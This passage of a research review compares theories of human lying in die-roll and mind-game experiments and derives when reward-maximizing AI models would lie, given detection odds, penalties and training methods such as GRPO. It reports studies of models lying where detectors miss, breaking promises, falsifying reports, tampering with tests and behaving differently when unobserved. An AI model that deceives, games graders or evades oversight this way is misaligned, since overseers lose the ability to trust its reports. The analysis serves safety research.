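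Mazar, Amir and Ariely found no effect of the payment per problem, according to Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, though Khalmetski and Sliwka describe the evidence as ambiguous. In the best-known experiment in the same article, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before the matrix task cheated less than people who recalled books they had read. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication by 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, which did not find this effect. In the main analysis, people who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more solved problems than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

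The replication tested the moral reminder, not the payment, so it doesn't contradict the finding on stakes. Gerlach and colleagues found about the same weak response to stakes in matrix tasks across 101 experiments, so that finding doesn't depend on the original study. But the reminder effect was the most direct evidence that people cheat less when they think about their own moral standards. Without it, self-concept maintenance is still a possible explanation for the weak response to stakes, but it has little direct support.

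Self-image alone also can't explain why people lie less when the computer records the draw, unless the record makes them think harder about what they are doing. People always know whether they have lied, so the record itself shouldn't change their self-image. The theory predicts the same response to a bigger prize in a mind game as in a die roll.

### Aversion to looking like a cheat

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg leave out the lying cost altogether. In their model, people dislike being thought to have cheated, and the dislike is proportional to how much money an observer would expect them to have taken. If a point pays *T* and a person draws *x* and reports *y*, their utility is

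$$T y - \theta \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid y)\, T\, [y - x']^{+}.$$

The sum is the observer's best guess at the amount stolen. For each possible true draw, it multiplies the draw's probability, given the report, by the money the person would have gained by lying. The plus sign means that reporting less than the true draw counts as zero cheating. *T* multiplies both the payment and the suspected theft, so it cancels when a person compares reports. Because suspicion is measured in money, the set of equilibria is therefore the same at every prize, and the amount of lying does not change with the prize.

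People in the model can behave differently even if they all have the same θ. Complete honesty can't be an equilibrium, because the observer would believe every report and anyone could claim the maximum without suspicion. If θ is above 2, everyone claiming the maximum can't be an equilibrium either, because the claim would look so suspicious that reporting zero would be better. In the equilibrium that Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg find most plausible, the extra money from a higher report exactly offsets the extra suspicion, so people are indifferent between all the reports. Some lie fully, some partially and some not at all.

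With θ set to 3, this equilibrium predicts that 37.5 percent of the Zurich students claim five francs, 26.8 percent claim four and 1.8 percent claim nothing. The observed figures were 35, 27.2 and 6.4 percent. With this single parameter, the model fits the top of the distribution well but predicts too few students claiming nothing.

The model also allows many other equilibria, which makes that fit less impressive. With the same θ, everyone could report zero, because observers could assume that the whole of any higher claim was stolen. In another equilibrium, people who draw high numbers often report zero. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg chose the equilibrium in which nobody reports less than they drew, and everyone who drew below a given number is equally likely to claim it falsely. The model also gives people who are indifferent between all the reports no particular reason to tell the truth.

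When the observer sees the draw, they know whether someone lied, so the model predicts that anyone with θ above 1 will be completely honest and anyone with θ below 1 will claim the maximum. If everyone had a θ of 3, nobody would lie in an observed task, but many participants in Rennes did. If θ varies between people, the model can fit a positive rate of lying, but that rate still doesn't depend on the prize, so the model can't fit the fall in lying that Le Maux and colleagues found at the highest payoffs.

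If people held back only because of how they look to others, everyone should claim the maximum when nobody can link a report to a person. The students in Zurich whose reports were double-anonymous did not all do so. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg point out that other experiments have found sizeable effects of anonymity. They also suggest that people may act as their own audience, avoiding reports that would look dishonest to an observer even when there isn't one.

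One proposed way to formalize self-concept maintenance is to assume that people protect the impression their report would give an imagined observer, whether or not they actually lied. Because this observer is present in every task, including an anonymous mind game, the model can explain honesty without an audience. But it also predicts that changing the stakes has no effect on lying in a mind game.

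### Fitting the stake data and the observability data together

The table compares the theories on three results. The last two columns show how lying should respond to a larger prize.

| Theory | Does recording the draw reduce lying? | Private die roll | Mind game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lying cost | No | Rises | Rises |
| Fixed lying cost and fixed reputation cost | Yes | Rises | Rises |
| Fixed lying cost and growing fear of exposure | Yes | Flat if the fear keeps pace with the prize | Rises |
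| Self-image | No | Flat or falls | Same as the die roll |
| Khalmetski and Sliwka's extension | Yes | Rises, flat or falls, depending on how fast discomfort grows | Same as the die roll |
| Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg | Yes | Flat | Flat |

The models that best fit die-roll experiments have a fixed lying cost and a fixed reputation cost, but they don't explain why a bigger prize adds so few lies. A cost to self-image can explain this, but it needs a separate reputation cost to explain why people lie less when someone records the draw. Three theories, each with a cost that rises with the prize, can fit both results: growing fear of exposure, Khalmetski and Sliwka's extension, and aversion to looking like a cheat.

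A small change to the model of Abeler and colleagues also fits both. If the prize *s* multiplies the two costs as well as the payoff, utility becomes

$$u = s\,[\,r - c\,L - \theta\,\Lambda(r)\,].$$

The prize no longer affects which report is best, so the standardized report stays at 0.23 whether a point pays 10 cents or 10 dollars. Recording the draw still reduces the share of liars from 13 to 4 percent. The change describes the behaviour more than it explains it, because it doesn't show why a lie should feel ten times as bad when it gains ten times as much. It does match what happened in Rennes, where people seemed to respond to points rather than euros.

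The surviving theories disagree about the mind game. If Kajackaite and Gneezy's result is right, the costs that grow with the prize depend at least partly on whether a lie could be proved, and only their theory predicts the contrast between the mind game and the die roll. But *High stakes* implies that most of the growth remains when proof is impossible. Both results can hold if the lying cost grows a little more slowly than the prize and a growing fear of exposure makes up the difference in tasks that could leave evidence. Lying would then rise slowly in mind games and stay level in die rolls. This explanation fits the decline in Rennes only if the combined cost grows faster than the prize when payoffs are high and the experimenter can identify every lie.

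## What reward maximization implies about stakes and detection

The theories that can fit the human data all include an aversion to lying that grows with the prize. An AI model that maximized reward would have no such aversion unless its developers built a matching penalty into the reward. Otherwise, its lying would depend only on how much reward a lie gains, how much the model loses if it is caught, and how often lies are caught.

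### The rule for an exact maximizer

Suppose a lie earns *G* more reward than the truth if nobody catches it and *F* less than the truth if somebody does, and let *p* be the detection probability. On average, lying changes the reward by

$$\Delta = (1-p)G - pF.$$

A model that maximizes expected reward exactly will lie whenever Δ is above zero, which happens when *G* is greater than *pF*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2 and *F* is 4, the threshold is *G* = 1, so the model never lies for a gain of 0.9 and always lies for a gain of 1.1.

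Becker reasoned about offenders in much the same way in *Crime and Punishment*, but people may also dislike risk, while an exact reward maximizer is indifferent to it. Catching one lie in a hundred and taking away 99 points deters the maximizer as well as catching one in five and taking away 4, because in both cases it starts lying only when *G* exceeds 1.

Multiplying *G* and *F* by the same number doesn't change whether a reward maximizer lies. A model that lies to gain 2 points at the risk of losing 4 will also lie to gain 200 at the risk of losing 400, if the detection probability is the same. For a maximizer, "sensitive to stakes" therefore means sensitive to the gain relative to the expected penalty. If *p* is zero, it lies for any positive gain, so it matches the money-maximizing benchmark and shows no response to stakes.

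A larger prize can even stop a maximizer from lying, if larger claims attract more checks. Suppose *F* is 4 and someone checks one in five claims that would gain 2 points, but half of those that would gain 3. The smaller lie gains 0.8 points on average and the larger one loses 0.5.

Some kinds of lie may also be easier to catch than others. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label the data for training language models. They assigned a reward of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. That makes *G* 1 and *F* 2, so an exact maximizer would lie if the detector caught fewer than one lie in three. Now suppose a detector catches half of all lies on average, but nine in ten of one kind and only one in ten of another. Catching half would deter lying if the rate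 were the same for every kind, but lies of the second kind still earn an average of 0.7 points more than the truth, so a maximizer would tell those and avoid the first kind. Cundy and Gleave found that honesty depended on the detector's accuracy, how much the model explored during training and how strongly training held it to its starting point.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's behaviour moves away from that of a *reference model*, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is typically a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a small β, the model can move far from the reference model for a little extra reward.

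When there are only two possible answers, a lie and the truth, the best lying rate is easy to derive. Let *q* be the rate at which the reference model lies and *x* the rate after training. Training then maximizes

$$x\Delta - \beta\left[x \ln\frac{x}{q} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-q}\right].$$

Raising *x* slightly adds reward at the rate Δ. It also adds to the penalty, at a rate of β times the amount by which the log odds of lying exceed those of the reference model. At the optimum the two are equal, so

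$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The odds of lying are the reference model's odds multiplied by an exponential of the reward difference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, which holds for any two answers the model could produce. The table applies the formula to a reference model that lies 1 percent of the time.

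| Average gain from lying (Δ) | Lying rate, β = 1 | Lying rate, β = 0.1 | Lying rate, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

When β is 0.1, increasing the average gain from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 1 raises the lying rate from about 3 percent to 60 percent and then to 99.6 percent. The same increases barely change the rate when β is 1. When β is 0.01, the model already lies almost every time at the smallest gain. An experimenter who tested only large gains would see little effect of gain size in the last column, and one who tested only small gains might see little effect in the first.

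GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 10<sup>43</sup>. A reward gain of less than 0.005 from lying would be enough to take a model from lying 1 percent of the time to 50 percent, so in practice the softer rule also makes lying nearly all-or-nothing.

Multiplying *G* and *F* by the same factor doesn't affect an exact maximizer, but it does affect a model trained with the penalty, because Δ grows while β stays the same. If lying gains 0.1 on average and β is 0.1, multiplying *G* and *F* by ten raises the average gain to 1 and the lying rate from 3 to 99.6 percent. If lying loses 0.1 on average, the same change cuts the rate from 0.4 percent to about one in two million. Raising *G* and *F* together therefore makes the model more consistent in giving whichever answer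 has the higher average reward. To leave the lying rate unchanged, developers would have to multiply β by ten as well.

The penalty for distance thus resembles the fixed lying cost in models of human behaviour. It restrains lying for small gains, but it doesn't grow with the prize, so a large enough prize outweighs it. Starting from a more honest reference model raises the gain needed, but slowly. With β at 0.1, each hundredfold fall in the reference model's lying rate adds only about 0.46 to the average gain at which the trained model lies half the time. That gain is 0.46 if the reference model lies once in a hundred answers, 0.92 if it lies once in ten thousand, and 1.38 if it lies once in a million.

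### When training erases the size of a reward

Both rules assume that training uses rewards at their full size. Several common methods change the rewards before using them, so reward training does not guarantee that a model responds to stakes.

Reward clipping became well known through DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. DQN limited every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1. If every reward is at least 1, the program learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that this can make the program do worse on the original goal.

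Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can also remove a deterrent. Suppose the truth earns 0, a missed lie earns 5 and a caught lie earns −20. With a 30% chance of being caught, lying loses 2.5 points on average. After clipping, a missed lie earns 1 and a caught one −1, so lying gains 0.4 on average. Clipping can also remove an incentive to lie. If the truth earns 1 and a missed lie earns 5, both earn 1 after clipping, so even a missed lie gains nothing over the truth.

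Many developers of language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards differently. The model answers the same prompt several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely.

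The division removes the size of the prize. Suppose *k* answers in a group of *N* earn *a* + *s* and the others earn *a*. The average is *a* + *sk*/*N*, and the standard deviation is *s*√(*k*(*N* − *k*))/*N*. The advantages of the higher-paid and lower-paid answers are therefore

$$A_{+} = \frac{s(N-k)/N}{s\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{-} = \frac{-sk/N}{s\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}.$$

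The prize *s* cancels. If one answer in a group of eight is a successful lie, its advantage is 2.65 and each honest answer's is −0.38, whether the lie gained 0.1 points or 100. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same formulas for answers that earn either 1 or 0. In groups of two, all that survives is which answer earned more, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*

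Normalization also changes what a penalty can do. Suppose a single check applies to the whole group, so that the grader either catches all *k* lies in it or misses all of them. If it misses them, each lie has an advantage of √((*N* − *k*)/*k*). If it catches them, each has the same advantage with a minus sign. The average is

$$(1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}},$$

which is positive whenever the grader catches fewer than half of the lies. Neither *G* nor *F* appears. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 and a detection probability of 0.3, a lie loses 0.5 points on average, but training would still make lying more common.

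If the grader checks each answer separately, the size of the penalty still has no effect in groups that contain only one lie. It matters again when a group contains both a caught lie and a missed one. For example, if the other six answers are honest, the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, the missed lie has an advantage of about 1 and the caught lie about −2.6. A severe penalty may therefore do little until lies become more common.

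Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a related distortion in models trained to forecast random yes-or-no outcomes. GRPO pushed the forecasts towards the extremes. On synthetic data, the average gap between the stated probability and the true frequency was about 0.24, but it fell to 0.002 when they left out the division by the standard deviation. The study tested forecasts rather than false reports, but whether someone catches a lie is also a random yes-or-no outcome, and the same division applies to the resulting rewards.

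*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that a tiny reward can have a large effect on training. The agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulator, earning 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for getting better at predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, almost all the difference in reward between attempts came from the bonus, and dividing by the spread of rewards in the group magnified that difference. Wang multiplied the bonus by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 in separate runs, and the largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7. In all three runs, the agents ended up completing at most 1 percent of their tasks. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus. A small gain from lying could have just as strong an effect if the answers in a group didn't differ in any other way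 that affected the reward.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO and the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 both leave out the division by the standard deviation. Without it, rewards of 0 and 1 in a group of two give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, and rewards of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1, so the larger reward has a larger effect.

With the division in place, the exponential formula no longer describes where training ends, even if developers penalize distance from a reference model. Vojnovic and Yun found that with two possible answers and very large groups, GRPO's end point depends only on β and the reference model. In the earlier case, the reference model lies 1 percent of the time and β is 0.1. If nobody catches a lie, Vojnovic and Yun's analysis implies a final lying rate of about 99 percent, whether the lie gains 0.1 points or 10. Under the exponential formula,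 the rate for a gain of 0.1 was 3 percent. Normalization can therefore make a model as insensitive to the size of the prize as people are, but with a very high rate of lying.

### Lies that training never reaches

The formulas describe where training would end if it ran to completion and the model tried every answer often enough. A real training run may stop long before that. The model also learns only from answers it gives, so training can't reward a lie that the model never tells.

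In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how often a group of *N* answers to the same prompt gives no information because every answer earns the same reward. If a fraction *x* of answers are lies, and all lies earn one amount and all honest answers another, the probability is *x*<sup>*N*</sup> + (1 − *x*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For a model that lies 1 percent of the time and gives eight answers to each prompt, about 92 percent of groups contain no lie. The lies in the other 8 percent can still affect training. If the model lies once in ten thousand answers, 10,000 prompts would produce about eight lies. If it lies once in a billion, they would almost certainly produce none, however large the reward.

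Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general form of this result. They show that the change in how common a trait is during a training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training changes each answer's probability. For lying, this is

$$x(1-x)(w_{lie} - w_{truth}),$$

where the two *w*'s are the factors for lies and honest answers. If *x* is zero the change is zero, even if lying would have earned a great deal. If *x* is small, progress is slow at first, so two training runs with the same rewards can end at very different lying rates. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's starting point influences which strategies training strengthens.

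Training can also strengthen dishonest behaviour that earns no reward itself. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a user, which was sometimes wrong. When at least half of the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Following hints had tended to coincide with correct answers, so training strengthened it. For the same reason, a model could start telling people what they want to hear, and neither *G* nor *F* would predict it.

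A trained model may not be a reward maximizer at all. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward shapes a model's behaviour but generally doesn't become the model's goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have told the two apart during training, so Højmark and colleagues test whether changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards changes its behaviour.

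This objection matters for any experiment that offers a model a prize in a prompt. Promising a model 50 dollars for a good sales figure doesn't pay it anything or change the reward it was trained on. The expected-reward rule predicts how the model will respond only if the model treats the promised money like reward. A model that had simply learned to exaggerate in sales reports might do so for any sum, or with no prize.

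Models that pursue reward are still a real possibility. *Physics of RL* points out that any pattern of reasoning that goes with high reward tends to become more common during training, and reasoning about how to earn reward is one such pattern. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. The maximizer is therefore best understood as a limiting case that strong training pushes towards when the model has tried the relevant lies and the training method preserves the size of rewards.

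### Being seen without being penalized

People can mind being seen to lie even when no punishment follows, but observation affects a reward maximizer only if it changes *p*, the chance that someone both catches the lie and penalizes it. If a developer records every answer but checks only one in ten, *p* is at most 0.1. If the developer records everything and penalizes nothing, *p* is zero, and the maximizer lies as much as it would with no record.

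In a private die roll, some people claim a five instead of a six because too many sixes look suspicious. A reward maximizer would do this only if suspicion reduced its reward. Suppose it rolled a one, and a false six gains 5 points while a false five gains 4. A caught lie gains nothing and loses 4 points. If a grader checks half of all sixes and no fives, a false six gains 0.5 points on average and a false five gains 4. The maximizer would claim a five and look like a person trying to seem honest. Without the checks, it would claim a six every time.

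The effect of observation also depends on whether the model can detect it. Suppose an uncaught lie gains 1 point and a caught lie loses 4, so lying raises expected reward only when the chance of being caught is below 0.2. In half of the training prompts the grader catches half of the lies, and in the rest it catches none. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the average detection probability is 0.25, and an exact maximizer always tells the truth. If something in the prompt reveals which kind it is, the maximizer tells the truth when the grader might catch a lie and lies every time when the grader can't. Its overall lying rate rises from zero to half, even though the rewards and the number of checks stay the same.

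Kajackaite and Gneezy found a different interaction between stakes and observability in people. Neither their mind game nor their ordinary private task had a penalty, so an exact maximizer would give the best-paid report in both, whatever the size of the prize. It could respond to stakes only in a task with a penalty, where Kajackaite and Gneezy's explanation would suggest a weaker response from people.

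### What carries over from people to models

The weak effect of payoff size on human lying is therefore no reason to expect an AI model to be as honest for a large reward as for a small one. People's reluctance to lie seems to grow with the prize, but the expected-reward rule includes no such reluctance. If the penalty and the probability of detection stay fixed, a large enough gain always makes lying worthwhile under that rule.

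Two other inferences fail for the same reason. Many people tell the truth in a mind game, but a maximizer would have no reason to, and a log that nobody acts on would not restrain it. The human evidence on punishment applies better to models. The expected-reward rule predicts that a model will lie less as the detection probability or the sanction rises, as the people Thielmann and Hilbig studied did, provided that clipping or normalization hasn't erased the size of the sanction.

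Developers could reproduce the flat human response by making the penalty for a caught lie proportional to the potential gain. If a caught lie loses four times what it would have gained undetected, an exact maximizer lies only when the detection probability is below one in five, whatever the prize. The penalty would then act like a human aversion to lying that grows with the prize. However, setting it requires knowing how much each lie could have gained, and it keeps the model honest only if the grader catches more than one lie in five at every level of stakes.

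A model could also inherit the human pattern, a low lying rate that hardly changes with the size of the prize, from its reference model, which learned from text that people wrote. This would require the reference model to show the pattern and reinforcement learning to preserve it. GX-Chen and colleagues show that training with a KL penalty preserves the reference model's relative odds between two answers that earn the same reward, so the pattern could survive if lying gained nothing on average. But with the KL coefficient β at 0.001, an average gain of 0.01 in reward would raise the lying rate from 1 percent to 99.6 percent.

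## How language models respond to stakes and to being watched

Experimenters can offer a language model a payoff by describing it in the prompt or by changing the reward the model receives during reinforcement learning. Only the training reward changes the model's parameters, although the model's input usually doesn't include the reward's value. A model's response to one kind of payoff is therefore weak evidence about its response to the other. For example, a model never rewarded for lying may still lie more when the prompt mentions a fortune, because people in the stories it learned from do.

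### Payoffs described in a prompt

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, varied a described payoff over a hundredfold range. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of one of six amounts, from 1,000 to 100,000 dollars. The model had to choose between giving the teammate credit and accepting the praise. Other dilemmas, such as one about a video-game player who could win a match by exploiting a bug, came from an existing collection.

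Researchers tested several sizes of the open-weight models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, along with Olmo 3 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the models had to answer immediately, they gave the honest option a higher probability than the deceptive one about 80 percent of the time. The probability of honesty tended to fall as the loss from being honest grew.

A fixed aversion to lying would produce a decline of this kind, but so would concern for the user. The user would lose the raise by speaking up, so a model trained to be helpful has more reason to recommend silence when the raise is $100,000 than when it is $1,000. The setup is closer to a sender-receiver game in which only the sender's gain rises than to a die roll. The models were also advising someone else, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's advice may differ from what it would do itself under pressure.

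The models became more honest when they reasoned before answering, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. In the human experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite, time to deliberate made people less honest. The models therefore don't simply reproduce how people behave, but they may reproduce how people write about moral choices, which could well be more honest than what people do in a laboratory.

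The written reasoning didn't reliably explain the lies. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning with the final decision removed and asked it to predict that decision. It was right in about 97 percent of the cases that ended in honesty, but only about 53 percent of those that ended in deception, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to tell whether a larger payoff made it lie.

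Many deceptive answers became honest when the researchers reworded the dilemma or sampled another answer, while honest answers seldom changed. A model that lied because lying had the higher expected payoff should lie however the question is worded. This instability also makes small experiments unreliable, since a change in wording between the low-payoff and high-payoff prompts could look like a response to the money. The order of the options matters too, because the models tended to favour whichever came last.

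In *Think Before You Lie*, honesty hurts someone other than the model. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gave models a payoff of their own, though the payoff was still only described, in strategic games with three to five players. The prompt gave the rules, the action the model had publicly announced and the number of other players who had announced a particular action. The model then had to state what it would really do. The study concluded that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

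However, the prompt also told the model to make a decision "to maximize your outcome". A model that broke its promise may have been following that instruction, whereas participants in the human experiments were free to decide how much they cared about the money. The study distinguishes lies that raise the liar's payoff at the group's expense from those that raise it without making the group worse off. This shows whether models lie when they gain from it, but not whether a larger payoff makes lying more common.

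The study ran each scenario five times and counted the majority decision, which could also make models look more consistent than they are. If a model breaks its promise in 30 percent of runs, the majority decision will be to break it only about 16 percent of the time. If the model breaks its promise in 70 percent of runs, the majority decision will be to break it about 84 percent of the time. A gradual response to the payoff would therefore look more abrupt than it is.

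In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate their reports in the die-roll task to human or machine agents. People's written instructions did not always ask language models for more cheating than they asked of human agents, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Adding task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

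A human agent told to lie may still refuse because lying feels wrong. The models complied more often, which suggests that an instruction more easily overrides any reluctance they have. Such compliance could also make a model ignore the stakes without making it honest. If it lies whenever someone asks it to, it will lie as often for a $1 prize as for a $50 prize.

### Changing the odds of being caught during training

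Cundy and Gleave tested the expected-reward rule more directly by varying how likely lies were to be detected during training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each pairing a question with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything has gone wrong with the app's recommendations. The prompt includes an internal log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this, and the deceptive one denies it. Because the truth is in the prompt, the experimenters can identify every lie, as in an observed task.

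The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. An undetected lie earned 1 point more than the truth, and a detected lie earned 2 points less. They trained some copies with GRPO, which rewards answers the model generates, and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of paired answers. The table shows three of the trained copies, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column is the average gain from lying if the detector were equally likely to catch every lie.

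| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Average gain from lying | Lying rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −1.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | −0.71 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −1.46 | 15% |

An agent that maximized its expected reward exactly would have told the truth in all three cases at those odds. But the models that Cundy and Gleave trained with GRPO lied in most of their answers whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies.

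The main reason is that some lies were more likely to be caught than others, and the models learned to tell the kinds that the detector tended to miss. The result is closer to reward maximization than the table suggests. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards in a group probably can't explain the result by itself. If all lies were equally likely to be caught, that division would favour lying only when the detector caught less than half of them, and the detector in the second row caught 57 percent.

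Another comparison supports the reward explanation. In the main experiments, the reward came from a model trained on simulated preferences between pairs of answers. Cundy and Gleave also trained a reward model directly on the assigned rewards, so that it could better distinguish lies the detector would catch from lies it would miss. At a given detection rate, this version generally produced more lying. A model that maximizes reward should lie more when the reward distinguishes these two kinds of lies more accurately.

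Cundy and Gleave also varied β, the penalty for moving away from a mostly honest reference model. When the detector caught roughly 70 percent of lies, models trained with β below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90 percent of the time, but lying fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 90 percent of lies, β made much less difference. This agrees with the reference-model formula. But Cundy and Gleave doubt that a high β is practical for frontier models, whose developers use ever lower values. At a β of 0.001, their models gave nearly identical, formulaic answers.

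DPO produced much less lying, under 25 percent at realistic detection rates, and lying rose gradually as detection became less likely. Both methods used the same labelled data, but a model trained with DPO doesn't try out its own answers, so it has less chance to learn which lies are rewarded. How much a model lies can therefore depend as much on how it explores as on its rewards.

Cundy and Gleave varied how reliably lies were detected, but not the stakes. Their results show that training can make a model respond sharply to detection, but they don't show what would happen if an undetected lie gained 10 points instead of 1. The models were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the human labellers were simulated.

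### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

An exact maximizer would also change its behaviour if it learned that its grader rewarded something different. Højmark and colleagues tested this on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

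The researchers wrote two sets of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model's work rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the same checkpoint on each set and compared how the copies behaved. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but never how a model acted, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

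Reversing both preferences rules out a misleading result. If the documents had described only the grader, a model following its developers' preferences could have inferred that they matched the grader's, and so appeared to follow the grader. When the two disagree, the model's choice shows which one has more influence.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either break the promise or leave a coding task unfinished. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise. The last column is the odds of breaking it in the first condition divided by the odds in the second.

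| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

An exact maximizer that fully accepted the documents would break its promise every time in the first condition and never in the second. The late checkpoint came fairly close to this behavior, but the early one did not. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

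To test whether the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better, Højmark and colleagues also implanted beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to users, the company's leadership and a fictional European law grew during training. When two of the other parties disagreed with each other, the documents' effect changed comparatively little. It should have grown too if the late checkpoint had only become better at learning from documents.

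The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents. Documents describing a grader who wanted task completion barely changed its behaviour, while those describing a grader who wanted honesty made it far more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the discussion of honesty made the model more likely to keep its word in both cases.

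They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by altering the tests that checked their code. On a coding-style choice, swapping the documents moved the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. The version that had learned to cheat moved by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Both models had learned to tamper with tests, so how often a model cheats in its own training environment is a poor guide to how much graders' preferences influence its choices elsewhere.

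The o3 evidence comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This suggests reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more sensitive to its grader. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean the procedure needs more adjustment.

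Even the late o3 checkpoint shows only that a model can respond to what earns reward, because the documents never varied the size of the reward for breaking a promise. A model could follow its grader's preferences every time and still behave the same way whether the reward is small or large.

### Why training runs might differ

The variety of training tasks could help explain why one run produces a model that pursues reward and another doesn't. A trick for passing one kind of coding test is useless elsewhere, but working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task. *Physics of RL* proposes, using a simple mathematical model, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, enough diversity lets reward-seeking prevail even if the model rarely reasons that way at first. The rarer that reasoning is initially, the more diversity it takes, and the relationship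 is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. A toy model can't show how much diversity a real training run would need.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper is by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, who test the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It could help researchers tell whether an increase in lying came from rewards for lies or from another trait that training was strengthening at the same time.

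Soubki and colleagues found that their language model learned to follow wrong hints even though only correct answers earned reward. They also simulated a much simpler model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They kept the reward the same in every run and varied only how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with good answers. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. Honesty should therefore become more common without a separate reward if honest answers to the training tasks are usually the better ones.

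### Telling a model that nobody is watching

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to behave differently when a reviewer is present, and *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that this tendency carries over to tasks outside the original training. The expected-reward rule predicts this tendency whenever the model can tell which answers someone will check and penalize.

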